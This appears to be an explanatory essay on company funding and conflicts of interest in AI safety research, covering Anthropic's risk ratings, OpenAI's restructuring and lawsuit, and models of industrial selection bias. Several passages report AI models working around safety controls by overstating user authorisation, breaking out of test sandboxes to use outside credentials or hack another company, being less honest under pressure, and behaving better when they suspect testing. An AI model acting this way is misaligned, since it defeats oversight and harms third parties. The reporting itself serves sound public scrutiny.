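# Company money and the credibility of AI safety research

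## What independence and conflict of interest mean in AI research

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers measure what a model can do (for example, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon), check whether it behaves as its makers intend (known as alignment), and build tools to monitor and control it. The companies that make the most capable models employ many of these researchers, fund others, and decide which outsiders may test a model before its release. These companies also sell the models, so they have a financial stake in what the research finds.

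On 1 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published a system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour at "low rather than very low". Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, so readers who cannot repeat them have to decide how far to trust that rating.

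Anthropic's rating of its own risk has some value as evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August, after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The system card also discloses that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, which would be an odd disclosure if Anthropic only wanted to reassure people. However, Anthropic chose the tests, the scale and the threshold for a rating worse than "low".

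Outside reviewers reached mixed verdicts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined one part of the August assessment, on the danger that AI speeds up the building of more powerful AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic gave the "low" rating again in November, for the 5.2 versions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, tentatively accepted that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but disputed the company's conclusions about the pace of its research.

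### Conflict of interest

The standard definition comes from medicine. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. For a safety researcher, the primary interest is an accurate account of what a model might do. Secondary interests, most of them legitimate, include salary, shares, promotion and the good opinion of colleagues. The committee explained that policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, not because it corrupts more.

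Because the definition refers to "risk", a conflict exists as soon as the circumstances do, whether or not bias follows. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, use a different definition, by Michael Davis and Andrew Stark, but make the same point that having a conflict does not imply acting on it. An Anthropic employee who rates an Anthropic model therefore has a conflict of interest because of their job, even if the rating is unbiased.

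People who are told they have a conflict of interest tend to object that their motives are good, or that critics should judge the work and ignore the finances. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives, and that many of the people who depend on a professional judgement cannot check it, or can check it only after the damage has happened. Checking is especially hard with an unreleased AI model, because hardly anyone outside the company can run it.

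Many policies speak of "actual" and "perceived" conflicts. The committee disliked this pairing because it suggests that a conflict becomes real only when someone's judgement gives way, but by then the problem is something else, such as misconduct. The pairing also invites accusations based only on an uninformed person's suspicion. It is more useful to distinguish the appearance of a conflict, which is what an outsider has reason to suspect, from the reality, which is an actual effect on what researchers study, find or publish. Either can exist without the other, and an appearance alone can make readers distrust sound research.

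Conflicts also come in degrees. The committee would ask how large the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. It would then ask how much harm a bad judgement could do and to whom the person must answer. Discretion matters a good deal in safety testing. In one of Anthropic's tests, a variant of Mythos 5.1 trained without the usual safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated targets instead of people. That judgement may well be right, but an interest could influence such a close call without anyone noticing.

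### Why bias need not be conscious

Experiments on other professions suggest that people with a stake usually believe what they say. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five deliberately ambiguous accounting cases. Some were told that the firm under audit had hired them, others that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the firm approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor, even though nobody was actually paying them to approve anything.

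In a second experiment, volunteers acted as advisers to the buyer or the seller of a company. Each then privately estimated the company's value and could earn a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. They knew their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

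The pay scheme made no significant difference. Advisers on a flat fee also favoured their own side, which suggests that paying researchers a fixed salary, with no bonus for favourable results, would not remove the problem. But the sums were only a few dollars, so the effect of a large shareholding cannot be determined from this experiment.

Moore and Loewenstein (2004) argue in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* that self-interest works automatically, while professional duty takes deliberate thought. In *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, the psychologist Jason Dana writes that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one, which is a much higher bar. People cannot detect this difference by introspection. Dana cites a survey in which 61% of medical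 residents said that drug companies' promotions did not influence them, but only 16% believed the same of other physicians.

### Independence

Independence is the freedom to choose questions, methods, conclusions and publication without needing the approval or goodwill of the company concerned. A researcher can have some of these freedoms and lack others. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company opened internal data to METR's staff, who reached their own conclusions and published the main ones freely. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR was independent in its verdict, then, but not in what it could show to support it. (Some outside evaluators now go further and place staff inside the companies as embedded evaluators.)

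A company can also control research earlier, when studies are being designed. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration on the 2020 US election in which academics needed approval from Meta, the owner of Facebook, for every experimental design. The outside observer overseeing the project called it "independence by permission". Company employees have even less freedom. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, said he left OpenAI in 2024 partly because he wanted more independence.

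### How company money reaches researchers

Salary is the most obvious way company money reaches researchers. Bosten and Kleinberg counted company affiliations in nearly 59,000 papers on language processing, the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots. Between 2000 and 2024, 27.65% of the papers had at least one author with a company affiliation, and in 2024 the share was above a third. The papers cover every topic in the field, so these figures give only a rough idea of how common company affiliations are in safety research.

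A researcher who owns shares in their employer has a financial stake in its future as well as a salary. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market when METR carried out its assessment, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An employee who holds stock while a company prepares to list has a direct interest in how investors judge its safety record. Reliable totals for safety researchers' shareholdings or pay are hard to find.

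Companies fund university researchers through grants and fellowships. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its funding or fellowships, but a search of a large publication database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge the company's money. Because one figure counts people and the other counts papers, the gap does not measure how many recipients fail to disclose their funding, but it is hard to reconcile with full disclosure. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) found that, in an earlier period, 15 to 20% of purely academic papers at three leading conferences mentioned a company in their acknowledgements.

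Help in kind may matter more than cash. It includes free computing time and access to models or, in METR's case, to Anthropic's internal data. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) sampled 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language processing and found that 87 used a model that someone else had already trained, nearly always with a company behind it. The paper adds that such reliance does not prove that companies have captured the field. Access that a company can withdraw at short notice ties researchers to it more strongly than a model anyone may download, which its maker cannot easily take back.

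The least visible channel is philanthropy from people who own part of an AI company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and has been a major donor to AI safety nonprofits for years. A nonprofit with a donor like this may take no money from any AI company and still depend on someone whose wealth rises with the value of one. Whether this is a serious conflict depends on how much of the donor's fortune is invested in the company and how closely the donor follows the nonprofit's work.

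### What the money could change

Company money could affect four separate things, and a critic who has evidence of one has not thereby shown the others.

Company money could change which questions researchers ask. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that corporate AI research focuses more on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, than on problems that appear in use, such as bias. One explanation is commercial interest. Another is that only the companies have access to unreleased models.

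Company influence could also change results without any fabrication. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the statistical standards in different studies of Facebook. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in ten. Research with outside academics on possible harms applied a stricter rule, with a correction for running many tests. A 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform was not significant under the stricter rule (0.076 after correction), but would have been under the looser one. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but here it was done for harms and not for benefits. A company can also get welcome results by supporting researchers whose honest methods already tend to produce them, a process called industrial selection.

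Company scientists generally need approval before they publish, so unwelcome findings can go unpublished. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a paper by Facebook employees on a measure that appeared to reduce hate speech. Some of the company's measures probably failed, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they know of no work the company has published on those.

Finally, a company's wording can affect how readers understand its findings. Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was also just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from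 one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it made the company sound more certain than it was.

The evidence on these four is uneven. Anyone can count papers and sort them by topic. Detecting an effect on results requires comparable studies with and without company money, which medicine has in quantity and AI safety mostly lacks. People can detect changes in wording only if they see two versions.

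### The case for research inside companies

Company research is still necessary. By 2024 industry was producing 90% of notable AI models, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and much about a model is visible only from inside the company that built it. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An outside laboratory with a few weeks' access would have little chance of catching behaviour that rare.

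Computing power is a second advantage. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate of well over $1.3 million to train one model that was modest in size even by 2023 standards, so most universities cannot afford experiments on training itself. Companies can also move quickly. Hagendorff and Meding found that company papers were about two years ahead of academic papers in taking up topics that later became fashionable, and did not lag behind in discussing social impact.

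Developers also have more power than outsiders to act on a finding. Anthropic tests whether its models will break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Outsiders can report such a fault, but only the developer can retrain the model. These figures may overstate the improvement, because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was under test more often than earlier Claude models, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test. A developer can also hold a model back, as Anthropic did in August with one that it calls Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several plausible reasons for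 that decision, some about safety and some about not helping competitors.

Specialists seem to see both risks and benefits in company involvement in AI research. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts in AI safety and ethics doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research but valued companies' data and talent. One of them also saw prejudice against universities among safety researchers who think little good work has come from them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, despite their criticism, do not want a complete separation between companies and academia. The Institute of Medicine's committee would allow a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery to help design its first clinical trial in exceptional cases, with safeguards, because nobody else may know enough to run it safely. The people who trained an AI model are often in the same position when it needs testing.

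## The promise of research free from financial obligations

OpenAI, now one of Anthropic's main competitors, began as an attempt to do advanced AI research without a company's financial interests. Its founders published their plan on 11 December 2015, when Google, Facebook and other large firms were doing much of this research. The plan records what they promised, but later documents, such as the terms OpenAI offered investors, its tax filings and its agreements with state governments, are better evidence of which promises it kept.

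### The 2015 announcement

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders wrote that because their research was "free from financial obligations", they could "better focus on a positive human impact". They planned to strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. Nine donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

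Some of these promises are firmer than others. Anyone can check whether an organization has shareholders, because that is a matter of legal form. Encouragement to publish is weaker than a right to publish, because it does not settle who decides when a researcher and a manager disagree. The founders also called the outcome uncertain, and wrote only that they were "hoping" to build an institution that could put a good result for everyone above its own interest.

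The text of OpenAI's founding announcement has changed since 2015. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted it on the day it appeared, including a sentence saying that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words from OpenAI's website. The sentence on that website now ends at "as possible", without "safely". This may be only a careless edit, but it is a reason to quote founding documents from dated copies.

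The founders argued that because a nonprofit has no shareholders to demand a profit from its research, its researchers can concentrate on what is good for people. Having no shareholders does remove that demand, but profit for shareholders is only one kind of secondary interest. Among the donors, Amazon Web Services sells the computing power that AI research uses, and Infosys sells information technology services. Elon Musk ran Tesla, which was developing its own AI, and SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) attributes his 2018 departure from OpenAI's board to that conflict of interest. None of this shows that a donor steered any research. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, welcomed the new organisation as an alternative to research guided by commercial interests, but questioned why nearly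 everyone involved came from the technology industry.

The argument also assumed that donations would be enough. A nonprofit has to pay salaries and buy computing time, and if its costs outgrow what donors will give, it must raise money from people who want something in return. In 2015 the founders thought they had far more money than they would soon need, but within four years donations were no longer enough.

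### The for-profit subsidiary of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. Investors and employees could share in the profits up to a cap, and the nonprofit would own everything above it. The first investors' cap was 100 times their investment.

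A cap that high limits how much investors can take from an enormous success, but does little to reduce the pressure to make money before investors reach it. OpenAI also wanted to attract staff with "startup-like equity", which would give its own safety researchers a stake in its commercial success.

OpenAI did add protections. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake. Members with a stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The voting rule covered conflicts of interest on the board, but not those of a researcher with shares who has to interpret an ambiguous test result. The experiments on auditors and advisers suggest that signing a form would not help much either.

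OpenAI also wrote in 2019 that its daily work would not change. It would develop technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It began selling access to its models the next year and launched ChatGPT in 2022.

### The mission statement in the tax filings

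American nonprofits describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they should keep their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's mission descriptions from 2016 to 2024.

The 2016 version repeated the phrase about being unconstrained by financial return. It also mentioned helping the world build safe AI, spreading the benefits widely and openly sharing OpenAI's "plans and capabilities". OpenAI deleted the promise of open sharing in 2018. In 2021 it changed the aim of helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself. It added the word "safely" in 2022, changed nothing in 2023, and in 2024 cut the whole statement to a single sentence stating its mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

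The last revision attracted the most criticism, because it removed both the references to safety and the phrase about financial return. OpenAI could fairly answer that it had used nearly the same sentence in March 2019, although that time it went on to mention building safe AGI and sharing the benefits.

How long the old phrase survived matters more than when OpenAI deleted it. OpenAI continued to describe itself to the tax authority as unconstrained by a need for financial return for years after it took on investors who expected one. Someone who relied on the filings alone would have dated the change in its financial obligations to 2024, five years late. The word "safely" calls for the same caution, because adding or deleting it does not show how much safety work OpenAI was doing.

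### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and have the business run by a public benefit corporation (PBC), a shareholder-owned company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI dropped the plan to remove the nonprofit from control after talks with the attorneys general, who supervise charities, of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. It completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

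According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new corporation, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and investors and current and former employees hold the remaining 47%. The new structure has no caps on profit. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them.

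The two attorneys general focused on safety. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the condition that directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the Foundation's board can also stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On paper, these rules are stricter than those of an ordinary company.

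Critics doubt it will work in practice. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had fought the original plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal but a significant step down from the nonprofit's previous control in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It worried most that almost the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The warrant rewards fast growth, which could influence decisions about delaying a model. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

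A year later, two of the Foundation's 11 directors served only on its own board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners. They were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The agreement requires only two. The review also points out that Sam Altman, the chief executive, has more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, which is a further conflict of interest.

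The OpenAI Foundation has a large financial interest in OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the value of that holding at the end of 2025. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year. It has promised $25 billion for health and what it calls AI resilience, which covers technical protection against harm from AI. Some outside safety researchers' grants may therefore come to depend on OpenAI's share price.

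The agreement with California also has a gap, because it contains nothing about researchers' freedom to publish. The text, published by the California Department of Justice (2025), covers board seats, safety decisions, conflict-of-interest policies and annual public reports on the mission. The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that the corporation must publish, had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce publication. Such concerns can be a good reason to withhold a paper, but outsiders can't easily tell them from commercial ones.

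### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's answer to its critics is that its mission needed more capital than any charity could raise. Altman said early on that OpenAI would probably need more money than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019). Microsoft alone had just invested $1 billion, as much as all the 2015 pledges combined. In a letter to staff that OpenAI published in May 2025, Altman wrote that the founders had not foreseen products, a business model or a need for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. The same month, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California that opponents of the restructuring had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

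He was right about the cost. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that the company will spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, 45 times the original pledge. The defence also has some force for safety research, because a small laboratory funded by donations might have stayed independent but had no advanced models to study.

The defence explains why OpenAI gave up the condition it set itself in 2015, but it does not show that the benefits of that condition survived. If freedom from financial obligations helped researchers focus on the public good, as the founders argued, then taking on such obligations should have weakened that focus, and OpenAI does not say by how much when it argues for raising capital. Needing capital also does not determine the terms on which a company raises it. OpenAI raised money with capped profits in 2019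 and removed the caps in 2025. Altman's reason was that a cap had made sense when one AI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. That is a reasonable account of how to attract investors, but on that account, competition determined how much of its original design OpenAI kept.

### The lawsuit over the founding promises

Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, after starting a competing AI company. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable trust and enriched themselves. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), he demanded up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come with no conditions and that he had himself proposed a for-profit structure, as long as he kept control.

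On 18 May 2026, a jury of nine in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that the verdict form required jurors to go no further once they found a claim out of time. So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises.

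OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk accepted in 2018 that it needed investors. If he did, he is poorly placed to complain about them. But OpenAI made its promises to the public, and one founder's private agreement does not settle what the charity owed to everyone else.

Musk said he would appeal. Some months after the verdict, Mondaq reported that he had not yet filed an appeal and that the judge had not granted his request for a separate final judgment, which would let him appeal at once. The rest of the case, including his competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, continued, and NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported in July that the judge had appointed a mediator. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported that another trial is due to start in Texas on 15 March 2027, but it concerns ChatGPT's place on Apple's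 phones and is unrelated to the founding promises.

### Commitments elsewhere and who can enforce them

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had left OpenAI, set up a public benefit corporation in 2021 with investors from the start, and never promised research free from financial obligations. In 2023 the company described the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic and would eventually elect most of its directors. The trust puts some distance between the board and the shareholders, but it doesn't change the pay or shares of Anthropic's safety researchers.

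Some nonprofit research groups refuse company money. METR, for example, does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Such a rule does not cover access to models or gifts from a company's shareholders.

| Commitment | What it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2015 announcement | Nothing by itself, though the nonprofit's legal purpose binds its directors | Attorneys general; possibly donors, if they sue in time |
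| OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California | Control by the Foundation, the mission-only rule for safety decisions, reports and notice of major changes | California's attorney general, in a San Francisco court |
| Anthropic's public benefit form | Directors must balance profit, the people affected and a public benefit | Shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed |
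| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of directors | The company and some large shareholders; a big enough majority of shareholders can change the terms |
| A nonprofit's refusal of company money | Its own fundraising | Its board, and any donor who made the refusal a condition |

OpenAI's commitments are the only ones in the table that a public official has specific power to enforce, because a charity still controls the company. But the Foundation's board can give up its special shares, and with them its control. The agreement requires the board to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, but doesn't explicitly give him a veto.

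In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blames a culture that puts growth before safety. This is close to what OpenAI's founders feared from commercial pressure in 2015. But his suit relies on public nuisance and unfair business practice laws, which also apply to companies that never made a founding promise.

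### What a founding statement can prove

In the 2015 announcement, OpenAI's founders publicly accepted that financial obligations can pull company research away from the public interest, which is the main argument critics now make about such research. OpenAI therefore cannot easily dismiss that argument as the suspicion of outsiders. The announcement is weaker evidence of the founders' private motives, because it was also a recruiting notice. They hoped that their goal and structure would matter most to "the best in the field".

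OpenAI's founding announcement set standards by which people can still judge the company. Researchers were to publish their work, the world was to share in any patents, and OpenAI was to create value for everyone "rather than shareholders". OpenAI clearly no longer meets the last standard, because it has had investors who expect a return since 2019 and removed the limit on that return in 2025.

Neither a founding statement nor a legal form can show how an organisation's researchers later behaved, since a laboratory can take investors' money and still report its results honestly, and a charity can publish poor work. Judging whether OpenAI's change of structure altered its safety findings requires examining the research itself and the accounts of people who worked there. Some of them later fell out with the company over what it would publish about AI's effects on the economy.

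## How funding can bias a body of research without dishonesty

A company can change what a field appears to have found, without changing any single result, by funding some kinds of honest work more than others. Philosophers of science describe two main ways of doing this. One is industrial selection, in which the company funds researchers whose honest methods already suit its interests. The other is industrial distraction, in which it funds accurate research on other causes of a problem, drawing attention away from its own product.

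If these arguments are right, the honesty of individual researchers is not enough to protect a field from bias. A safety researcher funded by an AI company could truthfully say that the money never affected a result, and the published research as a whole could still favor the company.

### A worked example

Suppose a hundred laboratories each do one study of whether a product causes harm. Fifty use method A, which finds harm in 60% of studies, and fifty use method B, which finds it in 20%. The A laboratories find harm in 30 studies and the B laboratories in 10, so 40 of the 100 studies find harm.

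Now the product's maker pays each B laboratory to do three studies instead of one. The B laboratories produce 150 studies, and 30 of them find harm. The A laboratories still produce 50, and 30 of those find harm. The share of studies finding harm has fallen from 40% to 30%, or 60 out of 200, although nobody altered a result.

The effect can continue after the funding stops. Suppose new scientists learn their method from existing laboratories in proportion to how much each one publishes. Three quarters of them will then learn method B, and after a generation 75 laboratories will use B and 25 will use A. If the company stops paying and every laboratory goes back to one study, each group will find harm in 15 studies, so 30% of all studies will still find harm.

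Readers could correct for much of this bias by comparing the two methods instead of counting studies, because each method still finds harm at the same rate as before. Either method could be the better one. If method A often finds harm that isn't there, the company's money may have made the literature more accurate. But the company chose method B because it liked the results, so any gain in accuracy would be accidental.

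### The heart drug case

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) developed the idea from a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, many heart specialists expected that drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats would also prevent heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years, while others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks.

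Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. The companies also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate these drugs. The funded researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the agency's advisory panels, and their measure gradually became standard even among scientists without company money. When Winkle noticed possible deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

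Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he worked with the companies, so checking whether his views had changed would not have revealed the effect of their money. The money changed how much research of his kind existed and how much influence he had.

The case does not prove that selection caused the disaster. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of medical trials, stresses that the theory seemed obvious and that small trials measuring heartbeats could not easily expose the mistake. The theory might have prevailed without company money. Holman and Bruner therefore used a simulation to test whether selection alone could mislead a field.

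### The simulation step by step

Their simulation is an agent-based model, a program in which many simulated people follow simple rules. Social scientists first used such models in the 1970s and 1980s to study segregation and cooperation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science*.

In Holman and Bruner's version, 20 scientists choose between two treatments. Treatment A works 50% of the time and treatment B 45%. In the heart drug case, A would be no drug and B the drug. In each round, every scientist runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever treatment they think is better. They then revise their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues in their network.

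The scientists differ in method as well as productivity, so B may succeed in 52% of one scientist's trials and 42% of another's. Occasionally a scientist leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, who starts with random beliefs but learns a method from an existing scientist. The more trials a scientist runs, the more likely the newcomer is to copy that scientist's method.

The company then starts funding every scientist whose method makes B look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. Funded scientists run 20 extra trials a round, or 100 in a version with more funding. The company does not directly change anyone's beliefs or methods, but the scientists it funds now supply more of the evidence their colleagues see, which persuades some colleagues to switch to B. They also train more of the newcomers, so their methods spread. The group settles on the better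 treatment less often than it would without the company, and more money makes the effect stronger.

If all the scientists use the same method, the company cannot select among them by method, so its money does not bias the research in this way. When methods vary, the group often settles on the worse treatment even without company money, because newcomers copy productive scientists whether or not they are right. Company money adds a consistent bias in one direction.

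Some evidence suggests that funding makes researchers more productive. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that academics with industry funding publish more. This fits the model, but companies may just prefer to fund academics who already publish a lot.

Public funding can make the problem worse. When Holman and Bruner added a public agency that funded the most productive scientists to their simulation, the group became less accurate, because company money had helped some of those scientists qualify. In the worked example, an agency that paid each of the busiest laboratories for one more study would choose the B laboratories, and the share finding harm would drop again, to 28% (70 out of 250). Public money helped in the simulation when the agency ignored company-funded trials.

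### Whether a company could pick the right scientists

In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows in advance how every scientist's trials will tend to turn out. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) object in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* that no real company could know this, so they built a model in which the company has to learn this from experience. It funds some of 100 scientists, sees their results, and becomes more likely to fund those whose results it liked.

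They expected the bias to weaken, but the company could still keep the scientists from agreeing on the truth. When methods varied enough, it could even lead most of them to the wrong conclusion. It did have to be patient, making half its choices at random to discover who was useful. A company that committed itself to its early favourites failed. Adding a funder that chose scientists by lottery offset part of the company's influence. (Most real funding lotteries first screen out weak proposals.)

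Philosophers usually think a variety of methods protects against error, because scientists who work differently can catch one another's mistakes. In both models, that variety also gives the company a choice. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that the rules for approving drugs limit industrial selection by narrowing the range of methods. AI safety researchers have fewer settled methods and can reasonably disagree, for example, about manipulation tests on simulated people, such as Anthropic's. If the models are a good guide, a company has plenty of room to select in a field like this.

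### Industrial distraction

Industrial distraction differs from industrial selection in that the company favours certain topics rather than certain methods. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which funded and publicised research on exercise and obesity. Critics worried that even good research on exercise would make sugary drinks seem a less important cause of obesity. They did not accuse the scientists of fraud or poor work.

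O'Connor and Freeborn explain this with an effect called "explaining away". Someone who is sneezing may suspect a cold, but will suspect it less after learning that the pollen count is high. The pollen count gives another explanation for the sneezing, though on its own it is not evidence about colds.

They then work through the obesity case with invented probabilities. A reader starts 60% confident that sugary drinks are causing obesity and 40% confident that inactivity is. The chance that obesity rises is 0.8 if only one of these is true, 0.9 if both are, and 0.1 if neither is. When the reader learns that obesity has risen, their confidence goes up to 77% for sugary drinks and 52% for inactivity.

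Next, research establishes that inactivity is definitely a cause. The probability that sugary drinks are also a cause becomes

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.63.

The reader's confidence has fallen from 77% to 63%, although nobody has offered any evidence that sugary drinks are harmless.

O'Connor and Freeborn argue that a reader who reasons correctly from accurate information can still be misled, because the company provides only some of the relevant facts. Someone who hears a lot about inactivity and little about sugar will misjudge their relative importance. Companies can also pick causes that the public is not yet thinking about, because new information about those changes people's beliefs the most.

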